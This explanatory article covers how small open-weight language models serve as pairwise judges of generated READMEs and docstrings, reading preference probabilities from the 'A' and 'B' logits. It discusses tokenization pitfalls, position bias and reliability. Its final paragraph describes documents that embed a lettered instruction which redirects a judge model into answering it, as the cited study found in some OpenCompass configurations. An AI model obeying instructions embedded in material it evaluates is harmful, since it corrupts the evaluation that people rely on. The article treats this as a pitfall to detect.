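# Small open-weight language models as pairwise judges of generated documentation: scoring from two logits and its reliability

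## What a pairwise judge of documentation is

A pairwise judge of documentation is a language model that reads two texts about the same software and chooses the better one. Researchers and software teams use these judges when models write more documentation than anyone has time to read. The texts can be docstrings (short descriptions in the code, next to the function they explain), README files, guides to a whole code repository, or model cards, which describe an AI model and its limits.

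A README is the page a visitor to a repository sees first, and it should explain what the project does and how to install and run it. In *The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation*, Saleh, Tesfay and colleagues (2026) built systems that write READMEs from source code and ran them on the same 180 GitHub repositories. One system puts the relevant code into a single prompt and generates the whole README at once. Another splits the job among a planner, writers and a reviewer, all running on the same language model, and it used about seven times as many tokens per README (56,242 against 7,840). The extra tokens are justified only if the second README is sufficiently better. To compare the two READMEs for one repository, someone could paste both into a prompt, label them A and B, and have a model with 7 billion parameters answer with one letter.

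### From two texts to one letter

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Install" may be a single token, while an unusual function name may take five. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Current models often have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. Logits have no fixed scale, and only the differences between them matter.

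The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z is a token's logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The leading token's probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 2. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a low temperature moves probability towards common tokens and a high one moves it towards rare tokens. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

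A judge that answers with one letter, without writing out reasons first, needs only one run of the model. Writing a paragraph takes hundreds of runs, because the program picks one token at a time and appends it to the text before running the model again. The judge's prompt stops where the answer should begin, and the program reads the logits of the two verdict tokens, "A" and "B". A softmax over those two logits alone gives a preference probability, such as 0.7 for A.

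Everything the judge uses has to fit into its context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. Two long READMEs plus instructions can exceed a small window, and whoever runs the judge then has to decide what to cut.

### What came before

The older way to grade generated documentation is to compare it with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same code. For docstrings, *Code2Doc* (2025) defines BLEU as a measure of how many of the generated text's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, according to *Context Matters* (2026).

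These metrics fit documentation badly. If the reference is "Run the installer before starting the server", a generated line with "after" in place of "before" shares six of its seven words but will break the reader's setup. "Install the package first, then launch the service" is correct but shares only "the" with the reference. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) makes the related criticism that word overlap treats different mistakes alike.

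The reference can also be worse than the generated text. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) examined the short notes that programmers attach to code changes. METEOR gave low scores to some generated notes that people rated highly, because they improved on the reference but used different words. Restricting the test to good references brought METEOR closer to human ratings, though language-model judges still tracked them more closely. The same problem occurs with READMEs. The two systems of Saleh and colleagues had nearly equal ROUGE-L scores, 0.2007 for the single prompt and 0.1964 for the team of agents. The researchers then checked by hand, for 20 of the repositories, which of 12 commonly recommended sections each README contained. The single prompt covered 49% of them, the agents 70%, and the human originals, which served as the reference for ROUGE,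 67%.

BLEU is still useful because it takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it. *Code2Doc* reports it for these reasons, while noting that it does not capture correctness, clarity or usefulness. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, finds that BLEU and ROUGE often correlate weakly with human preferences, but one of the studies it tabulates found that BLEU and METEOR rose with human ratings.

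The alternative is to have people compare the texts, as *RepoAgent* (Luo, Ye and colleagues, 2024) did for lack of an effective automatic method. Three evaluators compared generated documentation with human-written documentation for 150 classes and functions from each of two Python projects. They preferred the generated text in 70% of cases for one project and 91% for the other. These percentages are win rates, the shares of pairs in which one side's text was preferred. A language-model judge also produces win rates, but without human evaluators.

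*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularized that substitution and gave it its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". The paper studied chat assistants, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. On MT-Bench, the written verdicts of GPT-4, then the strongest judge available, agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where both named a winner, while two experts agreed with each other in 81%. When ties are included, and verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places are counted as ties, the figures drop to 66% and 63%.

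The same paper already reported the main biases. Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of where it stands in the prompt, by having one model answer each question twice and showing judges the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. They then padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Length seems to matter less to newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 models on MT-Bench, though it used only one prompt wording. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 25%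 higher, but they considered their data too limited to show whether this was a real bias.

### Comparing two texts or scoring one

A pairwise judge compares two texts, while a pointwise judge scores one text at a time. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (2026) uses a pointwise judge, which scores a repository's documentation from 1 to 5 on each of 14 criteria drawn from international standards, and again on 12 from GitHub's style guide. The repository's score is the mean over the criteria, and the study compares systems by the difference between their scores.

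For comparing two systems, asking which text is better seems more direct than scoring each text separately. Zheng and colleagues expected separate scores to miss subtle differences and to shift more when the judge model changes. They objected to pairwise comparison because it requires too many pairs when there are many systems (45 for ten systems), but that isn't a problem with only two.

Pairwise comparison can magnify differences that should not affect the verdict. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting the losing answers in MT-Bench pairs to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, then having four open-weight models judge again. The readout was close to the one described above, with logits for "A", "B" and a tie taken in both orders. The rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and about 9% of preferences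 derived from separate scores. The two 70-billion-class models were about as susceptible to the rewriting as the two with 3 billion parameters, so a bigger judge would not have fixed the problem. When both answers followed their instructions equally well, the pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of cases, while separate scores were identical in 85% to 93%.

That last result can be read two ways, because a pointwise judge that gives the same mark nearly every time resists distraction but may also miss a real, modest improvement. A forced choice, however, can produce a winner even when the two answers would get almost the same mark. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small commercial OpenAI models judged 29 deliberately close pairs of answers, 50 times each. The models' own marks for the two answers differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. They still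 picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the repeated verdicts went against the majority for the same pair. A verdict that README A won therefore doesn't show whether A is much better than B or hardly different.

A separate choice is whether to give the judge a reference. The judges in *RepoSummary* (2025) receive the features listed in a project's human-written documentation and check which of them the generated version covers. The prompt in the README case above contains neither a reference nor source code, so the judge can detect that one README lacks an installation section but cannot check whether the installation command in the other works. In a small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings with the plain prompt, but in 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a reference solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

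### Why use a small open-weight model

Small open-weight models, which have up to about 14 billion parameters and weights that are free to download, are much weaker judges than the best models available to rent, but they have other advantages. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) lists the drawbacks of proprietary judges as cost, delay, text that leaves the local network, and versions that change without notice.

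Input tokens account for nearly all the cost of a judge that answers with one letter. At the list prices that Norman and colleagues recorded in April 2026, a million input tokens cost $0.20 for a hosted Qwen 3 8B and $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Ten thousand judgments with 6,000-token prompts would therefore cost $12 with Qwen or $300 with Opus, and twice as much if every pair is judged in both orders. An organization may also forbid sending documentation of unreleased code to an outside service.

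A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas companies sometimes update the models they host without notice. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) ran four open-weight judges of 3 to 14 billion parameters on Apple computers, using greedy decoding in a set-up that returns the same output every time. The OpenAI models in the study offered no fully deterministic setting. The open-weight judges took about 20 hours to judge two collections of pairs.

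The deciding reason to use an open-weight model as a two-logit judge is access to the logits. Most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues do not expose token probabilities, so the study had to leave out calibration, the check of whether judgments given 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Tripathi and colleagues used only open models because of this limitation.

Small models are weaker judges than large ones, and how much weaker depends on the task. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters at marking answers right or wrong with the correct answer in the prompt, mostly on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When limited to ten tokens, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was right 89.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 77.5% and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 43%. Qwen2.5-7B rose to 86.6% when it could reason at length first, which a judge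 that answers in one step cannot do. Success at marking answers carried over poorly to judging open-ended quality. Phi-4's scores for MT-Bench conversations had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of two much larger models.

Long texts by experts are perhaps closer to documentation. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) compared small judges' accuracy scores on such texts with GPT-4o's and found average correlations of 0.65 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B. A majority vote of these two and a third open model, Mistral-Nemo, reached 0.82. But these figures only measure how closely small judges match a larger model, and don't include the experts' own judgments.

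### Three questions to ask of a judge

People tend to use "reliable" for three different properties of a judge: it gives the same answer when asked again, irrelevant factors don't influence its answers, and its answers track what readers need. Having one of these properties is little evidence of having the others. For example, a program that always prints "A" is perfectly repeatable, but its output doesn't track what readers need.

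A judge can give nearly the same verdicts on every run and still have a strong position bias. Norman and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero and read the written verdicts. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. No other judge they tested for repeatability scored higher, so anyone choosing on repeatability alone would have picked this model. But it also had the worst position bias of all 21 judges. Its share of wins for the first position was 19 percentage points away from an even split, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

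Its accuracy was poor too. On JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct, Qwen 3 8B matched the label 64.5% of the time. Some of those matches would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is p_o, and the agreement expected by chance is p_e. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.289 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875.

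Running the judge again answers the question about repetition. Testing for irrelevant influences takes an experiment, such as swapping the two READMEs or changing their tone while keeping the content fixed. Only the question about readers needs human readers, and for documentation it is the least explored. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of language-model judges in software engineering up to August 2025. Its table lists 27 studies that judged generated code and eight that judged code summaries, but has no entry for READMEs.

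## How two logits become a preference probability

Programmers call a single run of a model a forward pass. To compare two READMEs with one forward pass, a program goes through these steps:

1. Put the instructions and both READMEs into one prompt that ends where the answer should begin.
2. Split the prompt into tokens and run the model on them once.
3. Take the logits at the last position. The model produces a list of logits at every position of its input, and each list scores the candidates for the next token. The last list therefore scores the candidates for the first token of the answer.
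4. Look up the vocabulary numbers (token identifiers) of "A" and "B", and pick out their two logits.
5. Apply the softmax to those two logits alone.

This kind of readout is common in evaluating chat models. AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known ranking, computes its win rates from the probabilities of a single output token, according to *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026).

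### Only the difference matters

With two tokens, the softmax has two terms in its denominator. Dividing the top and bottom by the exponential of A's logit leaves a formula that contains only the difference between the logits:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}$$

Suppose the judge gives "A" a logit of 21.3 and "B" a logit of 20.1. The difference is 1.2, and e to the power of −1.2 is about 0.301, so the preference probability for A is 1/1.301, or 0.769. B gets the remaining 0.231. Logits of 1.3 and 0.1 would give the same result. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and 4 gives 0.98.

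A temperature other than 1 changes the preference probability because it divides the difference between the logits. At a temperature of 0.5, the same two logits give 0.917, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability approaches 1. People who run a judge "at temperature zero" still compute the preference probability from the unscaled logits. For example, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses greedy decoding and applies a softmax to the raw logits of "A" and "B".

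There is a longer route to the same number. A program can first compute each token's probability over the whole vocabulary and then rescale the two it needs so that they add up to one. If S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, it cancels:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)} = \frac{e^{z_A}/S}{e^{z_A}/S+e^{z_B}/S} = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}$$

AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.llm_judge* (2026) uses this method with "yes" and "no" as the answers, to predict whether an AI system will get a test question right. In the README example, the full-vocabulary probabilities could be 0.60 for "A" and 0.18 for "B", or 0.0060 and 0.0018. Both pairs give a preference probability of 0.769, but with the second pair the model would almost certainly write something other than a verdict.

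Because of the cancellation, log-probabilities, the logarithms of the full-vocabulary probabilities, work as well as logits. Some commercial services return them, and *ReGround* (2026) uses them in the same two-option formula to score whether a passage helps to address a reviewer's comment. However, the services usually list only the most likely tokens. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which reads ratings from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the top 20 tokens, and the researchers gave any missing rating a probability of 0.00001. In a pairwise judge, this substitute value would cause little error if "A" had nearly all the probability and only "B" was missing. If both letters were missing, any such pair would score exactly 0.5, regardless of the texts. A downloaded model avoids this problem because it returns values for all tokens.

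### The original method and its alternative

The method comes from Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, who wanted to assess generated text with open models of moderate size. Their prompt showed two summaries and asked, for example, which was more consistent, "Summary A or Summary B". They defined the probability that text i is better than text j as

$$p_{ij} = \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{prompt})}{P(w_i \mid \text{prompt})+P(w_j \mid \text{prompt})}$$

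where the two w's are the answers that stand for the two texts. This is the rescaling above, written for answers of any length.

The experiments used FlanT5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters and Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, the 16 summaries of each article were ranked by how many pairwise comparisons each won. The 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.33 to 0.51, depending on the quality being rated. When the same model instead wrote a score for each summary, the correlations were 0.04 to 0.20. The 220-million-parameter model was not useful with either method.

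Another test is closer to documentation because its texts had to match structured data. The FlanT5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters both scored 0.41 on judging fluency. On judging whether the text had the same meaning as the data, the smaller model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.52. A small judge that can pick the better-written README may therefore be much worse at picking the more accurate one, even with the source material in the prompt.

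Liusie and colleagues also gave an alternative for models that hide their probabilities. The program asks for a verdict K times, with random sampling switched on, and uses the share of verdicts that favour a text as its preference probability. (At temperature zero, the share would nearly always be 0 or 1.) This share is an estimate, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

If the model's preference probability is 0.769, estimating it from ten sampled answers gives a standard error of 0.13, and using a hundred gives 0.04. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 1,800 samples. A single forward pass gives the probability directly, apart from rounding error.

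The ten thousand Claude Opus 4.6 judgments that cost $300 with one call each would cost $30,000 with a hundred samples each, if the provider charged for the full prompt every time. On a local GPU, a program could process the prompt once and draw all the letters from the resulting distribution, but it could also read the probabilities directly from that distribution without sampling.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for ratings. G-Eval, a 2023 scoring method, defined its score as the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Its closed model did not expose those probabilities, so G-Eval approximated them by repeated sampling. Ong and colleagues used an open 31-billion-parameter model as their judge and needed one forward pass per rating.

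The simplest option is to keep only the letter the judge outputs and discard its probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls a single sampled yes-or-no verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the underlying probability, since 0.51 and 0.99 both usually come out as "yes". Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of a judge's distribution consistently outperformed its single most likely verdict. But Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the same overall pattern of agreement with human raters whether using the most likely rating or the weighted mean. For a single pair with two options, choosing between the probability and the more likely letter can't change the winner, because that letter is always the one above 0.5. The choice matters when averaging many judgments or setting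 aside the close ones.

Sampling is useful when the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which used such a judge, the verdict token had a median probability of 1.000 over 279 responses, with a minimum of 0.99998, because the written reasoning had already settled the answer. The two-logit formula would return almost exactly 0 or 1 for this judge, even if a second run with different reasoning might have produced the other letter. Repeated sampling could detect that variation.

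### Reading the right token

The formula returns a plausible number for any two tokens, so choosing the wrong ones causes no error message. The most common mistake is overlooking a space. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so "A" and " A" are different tokens with different logits. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1, where "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. The natural next token after a prompt that ends in "Answer:" is the letter with a space, but if the prompt already ends in a space, it is the letter alone.

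*Mind the Gap* compared these two arrangements on multiple-choice questions, using 15 open-weight models. Attaching the space to the letter raised every model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than three percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 69.4% to 71.0%. On another test, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The change also put a different model at the top of the MMLU ranking. Pairwise judging uses the same readout and may well be just as sensitive, so comparisons between judges should handle the space the same way for each.

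The right token also depends on the chat template, which adds to the prompt the special markers that surround each turn in a chat model's training conversations. The template ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, so the last position is the end of that marker instead of the end of the question. In many templates the answer then starts on a new line without a space, so the right token is "A" rather than " A". The AIMS Foundations code uses no template, although its default judge is a chat model, and it reads " yes" and " no" after "Answer:". Those tokens fit that prompt, but they could be the wrong ones if a template were added.

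Even in a published set-up, the prompt may not match the way the program reads the verdict. The prompt that Badshah and colleagues print asks for the verdict in brackets, so a model that followed it would begin with a bracket, but the program reads the logits for "A" and "B" at that position. The readout still worked to some extent. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it picked the answer people preferred in 73% to 76% of cases on three collections of chat answers, from which the researchers had removed ties.

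Narayanan's set-up is a good one to copy. It reads ratings of news summaries from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in one forward pass and with the chat template. The program stops if a label isn't a single token, whereas the AIMS code takes the last piece of whatever the tokenizer returns, so a split label would go unnoticed. Narayanan's program also records the total probability of the five rating tokens before rescaling, which was never less than 0.9997. It adds padding tokens to the left of shorter prompts so that the model can process prompts of different lengths together. If the padding were on the right, the program would read a shorter prompt's logits at a padding token.

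A model may also split the probability of one answer across several spellings. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.50 and " A" has 0.10, while "B" and " B" have 0.15 each. Using only the tokens without a leading space gives A a preference probability of 0.50/0.65, or 0.769. Adding both spellings of each letter gives 0.60/0.90, or 0.667. *Auditing the Judge* adds the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict before rescaling, which seems safer when more than one spelling has noticeable probability.

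### Labels that span several tokens

"Summary A" and "Summary B", the answers in the formula of Liusie and colleagues, are longer than one token and begin with the same word. Reading only the first token would say nothing about the choice. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$P(\text{Summary A}) = P(\text{Summary}) \times P(\text{A} \mid \text{Summary})$$

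The first factor is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the preference probability. A program can therefore put the word "Summary" at the end of the prompt and read the logits of the letters that could follow it. If the labels don't start with the same word, the program has to score each one in full. *JET* (2026) scores answers written out as text this way. It feeds in each candidate's tokens one at a time and takes their probabilities over the full vocabulary, without sampling or temperature scaling.

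Numeric scores cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score single answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. One way to read such a score is to average the numbers that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. This assumes that each score is one token, but Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). A coherence score of 85 starts with the token "8", so this method counts it as 8.

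The study counted an answer as misaligned only if its coherence was at least 50. With every coherence score reduced to a single digit, the program would have rejected all the answers without raising an error, and every model would have seemed free of misalignment. Nadaf found the problem by inspecting the judge's first tokens before scoring anything, and solved it by letting the judge write out the whole score in a fixed format. The resulting scores were coarser, with only ten different alignment values across 2,100 answers, all multiples of five.

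Checking that the model is about to write a number would not have caught this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reads a 0–100 score from the first token, and it excludes answers where numbers and refusals together have a probability below 0.25. This is a sensible precaution against judges that write something else, but "8" would pass even when it is only the first digit of a longer score. Decimals have the same problem, because 3.8 splits into "3", "." and "8", as *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out.

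A pairwise judge with the labels "A" and "B" avoids the problem, but numbering the systems can bring it back. If the tokenizer uses one token per digit, "10" and "11" both start with the token "1". A program that uses only the first token of each label then compares a logit with itself and returns a preference probability of 0.5 for every pair.

### What two options leave out

The two probabilities must add up to one, so they can't show whether the READMEs are equally good or both bad. The judge may return 0.769 for A when neither README explains how to install the software, just as it might when both are excellent.

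Adding a third answer, "C" for a tie, is easy in principle. Suppose "C" had a logit of 21.0 in the example. A softmax over all three would give 0.49 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.36 for a tie. The two-option version of the same logits is still 0.769, and the considerable probability of a tie has disappeared. (In practice, mentioning a tie in the prompt would also change the logits of "A" and "B".)

Small judges may rarely declare a tie when offered the option, even when they have no stable preference. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 compared short continuations of web pages and could answer "C" if they were about equally good, but it did so in only 0.3% of calls. Phi-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the study recorded 22.8% of comparisons as ties because the two verdicts disagreed.

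### What 0.769 means

The preference probability describes how strongly the judge favours one answer over the other for a given prompt. It does not measure how much better one text is. If two READMEs are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, the judge could give the clean copy 0.95, although the difference hardly matters to a reader. If one README has much better installation instructions and the other much better examples, the probability may be near 0.5 even though the texts differ a great deal.

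The mathematics encourages this confusion. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, gives each text a strength s and sets the probability that i beats j to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

This has the same form as the option softmax. For a single pair, the logit difference of 1.2 only restates the preference probability of 0.769 on another scale and doesn't measure a difference in quality. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fits the strengths to preference probabilities from many comparisons, after correcting those probabilities for position bias. The fitted strengths put all the texts on a common scale, but that scale still measures what the judge prefers.

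Badshah and colleagues also asked their judges to state their confidence as a number from 0.0, for a total guess, to 1.0, for absolute certainty. The judge generates this number as text, so it need not match the probability computed from the logits for "A" and "B". With Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, the stated numbers separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance, while the probabilities from the logits did modestly better. A calibration test is needed to establish whether either number matches the chance that the verdict is right.

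A win rate summarizes a set of pairs, each with its own preference probability. Liusie and colleagues counted every probability above 0.5 as a win. Averaging the probabilities is also common and can produce a different winner. Suppose system A's README gets a probability of 0.55 in six repositories and 0.05 in the other four. System A then has a win rate of 60%, but its average preference probability is only 0.35.

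## Whether the first token is the judge's verdict

Anyone who reads a verdict from two logits assumes that the judge would state its choice in the next token. But chat models often start with other words, such as "The second README is clearer because". Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.030 and "B" 0.009, while the remaining 0.961 lies on words such as "The" and "Both". The option softmax divides 0.030 by the sum of the two, 0.039, and returns 0.77 for "A". The judge in the earlier README example got the same result, but with 0.60 on "A" and 0.18 on "B", it would usually answer with a letter.

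Even the 0.030 may have little to do with the verdict. Unlike "B", "A" is also an English word, so some of its probability may belong to openings such as "A quick look at both files shows". Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, call this problem "misinterpretation" and use "misalignment" for cases where the most probable first token isn't a label. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid label for only 9.5% of questions. Improbable labels can still carry information about the choice, since comparing their probabilities gave the right answer to 63.1% of the questions, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%.

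Two earlier studies of multiple-choice questions compared the first token with the text that chat models then wrote. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token often differed from the written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers to changes in the questions, except with Mistral, where the two matched and were about equally robust.

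### How often judges start with something else

Villuri and colleagues tested the assumption on five open-weight models acting as pairwise judges: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The judges compared 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, mostly to technical questions, and 419 from LLMBar, a test of short instruction-following tasks. Each prompt ended by asking for an answer of exactly one character, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode.

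Each verdict was obtained in two ways. The first was a forced read, which took whichever verdict token had the higher logit at the first position, even if the judge would have written something else. In the second, the judge wrote up to 500 tokens, and a program searched the text for a statement such as "the answer is X". If the program found none, the judge tried again with a limit of 1,500 tokens.

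Llama and Phi began their responses with a verdict token on more than 97% of JudgeBench pairs, while the Qwen3 models did so on 51% to 88%. The table also gives the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers a different text after the two swap places. The last column uses the first token if it is a verdict and the written verdict otherwise.

| Judge on JudgeBench | Verdict tokens | Pairs without a leading verdict | Flip rate, forced read | Flip rate, with written verdicts |
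|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | X / Y | 49.4% | 73.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | A / B | 33.9% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 / 2 | 32.4% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | X / Y | 33.7% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | X / Y | 11.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | X / Y | 2.9% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | X / Y | 0.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |

The difference comes entirely from the 924 pairs, across all conditions, where the judge would have started its response with something other than a verdict. On these pairs, the forced read flipped 89.7% of the time and the written verdict 47.5%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a flip means that the judge picked the same position in the prompt both times. In 827 of the 829 flips under the forced read, it picked the first position, so the two logits mostly reflected which text came first.

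However, the two readouts differed in accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, and by at most 6.7 points. A judge that always picks the first text is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The written verdicts on these difficult pairs were also close to chance, so accuracy was similar with either readout.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that the forced read misleads people who audit a judge more than people who use one. But this holds only if users show the judge every pair in both orders. If system A's README always came first and a third of the pairs had a forced read, A would win nearly all of that third regardless of quality.

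A judge's written answer can favor a different response from the one its first token chose. For each judge, the researchers took 300 pairs where the first token was a verdict and compared that token with the written answer's conclusion. Among the answers the program could parse, Qwen3-4B ended on the other letter in 5.5%, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, Qwen3-8B in 2.8% and Llama in none. A typical case opened with "X" and then argued that response Y followed the instruction better. Phi nearly always started with a verdict but changed it about as often as Qwen3-4B, which shows that failing to start with a verdict and changing it later are separate problems.

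The evidence for the first-place effect comes from one model family, since Llama and Phi had too few such pairs to analyse. How often a model leads with a verdict also depends heavily on the task and prompt. With the same labels, Qwen3-8B led with a verdict on every LLMBar pair but on only half of the JudgeBench pairs. Llama-3.1-8B rarely began with a label in the multiple-choice test above, but did so on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs. A rate from either benchmark therefore does not predict how often a judge will lead with a verdict when it compares two READMEs.

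Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge's first token is a verdict, along with the readout and the labels. This rate requires no human labels and can be computed from the forward passes that already produce the verdicts. As a compromise, they also suggest using the first token when it is a verdict and letting the judge write only when it isn't. This would have avoided writing in 85.5% of cases, but it keeps the verdicts that the judge would have reversed after writing.

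### Checking the probability on the two labels

A related check adds up the probabilities of the two labels before rescaling. This sum, often called option mass, is 0.039 in the opening example and 0.78 for the judge that usually answers with a letter. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that scoring a fixed set of answers is valid only if the probability outside the set is also reported or accounted for. It gives an identity that separates two kinds of error. For a pair in which A is the right answer, and with M as the option mass, it becomes

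$$-\ln P(A) = -\ln\frac{P(A)}{M} - \ln M$$

The left side is the log loss, a standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. For the first judge in the opening example, it is about 3.5, of which 0.26 comes from the choice between the labels and 3.24 from the probability on other words. For the second judge, the two parts are 0.26 and 0.25. The two judges look identical because the preference probability depends only on the first part.

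*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a median option mass below 0.5 as a failure. Wang and colleagues use the same threshold to locate the verdict in longer answers, taking the last position where the judgment tokens have more than half the probability. The most probable token is also worth recording. If "A" has a probability of 0.26, "B" 0.25 and "The" 0.49, the option mass is 0.51, which passes the threshold, but the judge will start with "The".

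Scores with a low option mass need testing against known answers, because some are still informative and others are not. Guo and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice question and asked them to forecast, by choosing one of five numbers, how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was one of those letters in 118 of 120 prompts, and the five numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The rescaled forecasts of three Qwen3 models were no better than chance. On average, they were higher for a question the reader got right than for one the reader got wrong 49% of the time. In another test, the same models assessed their own answers. The words "True" and "False" also had almost no probability, but comparing them still ranked a right answer above a wrong one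 66% of the time.

A model card or a README for an AI system may include sample prompts. If one of them ends with "Answer A or B", the judge may respond to it instead of comparing the documents. The option mass would still be close to 1, so checking it would not reveal the problem. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, quote a lettered question and read the judge's first "A" or "B". Deleting the quoted instruction stopped the Qwen3 models from answering it, but this can't be done when the instruction is part of the documentation being assessed. With labels that appear in neither document, perhaps "X" and "Y", the error would show up as a low option mass.

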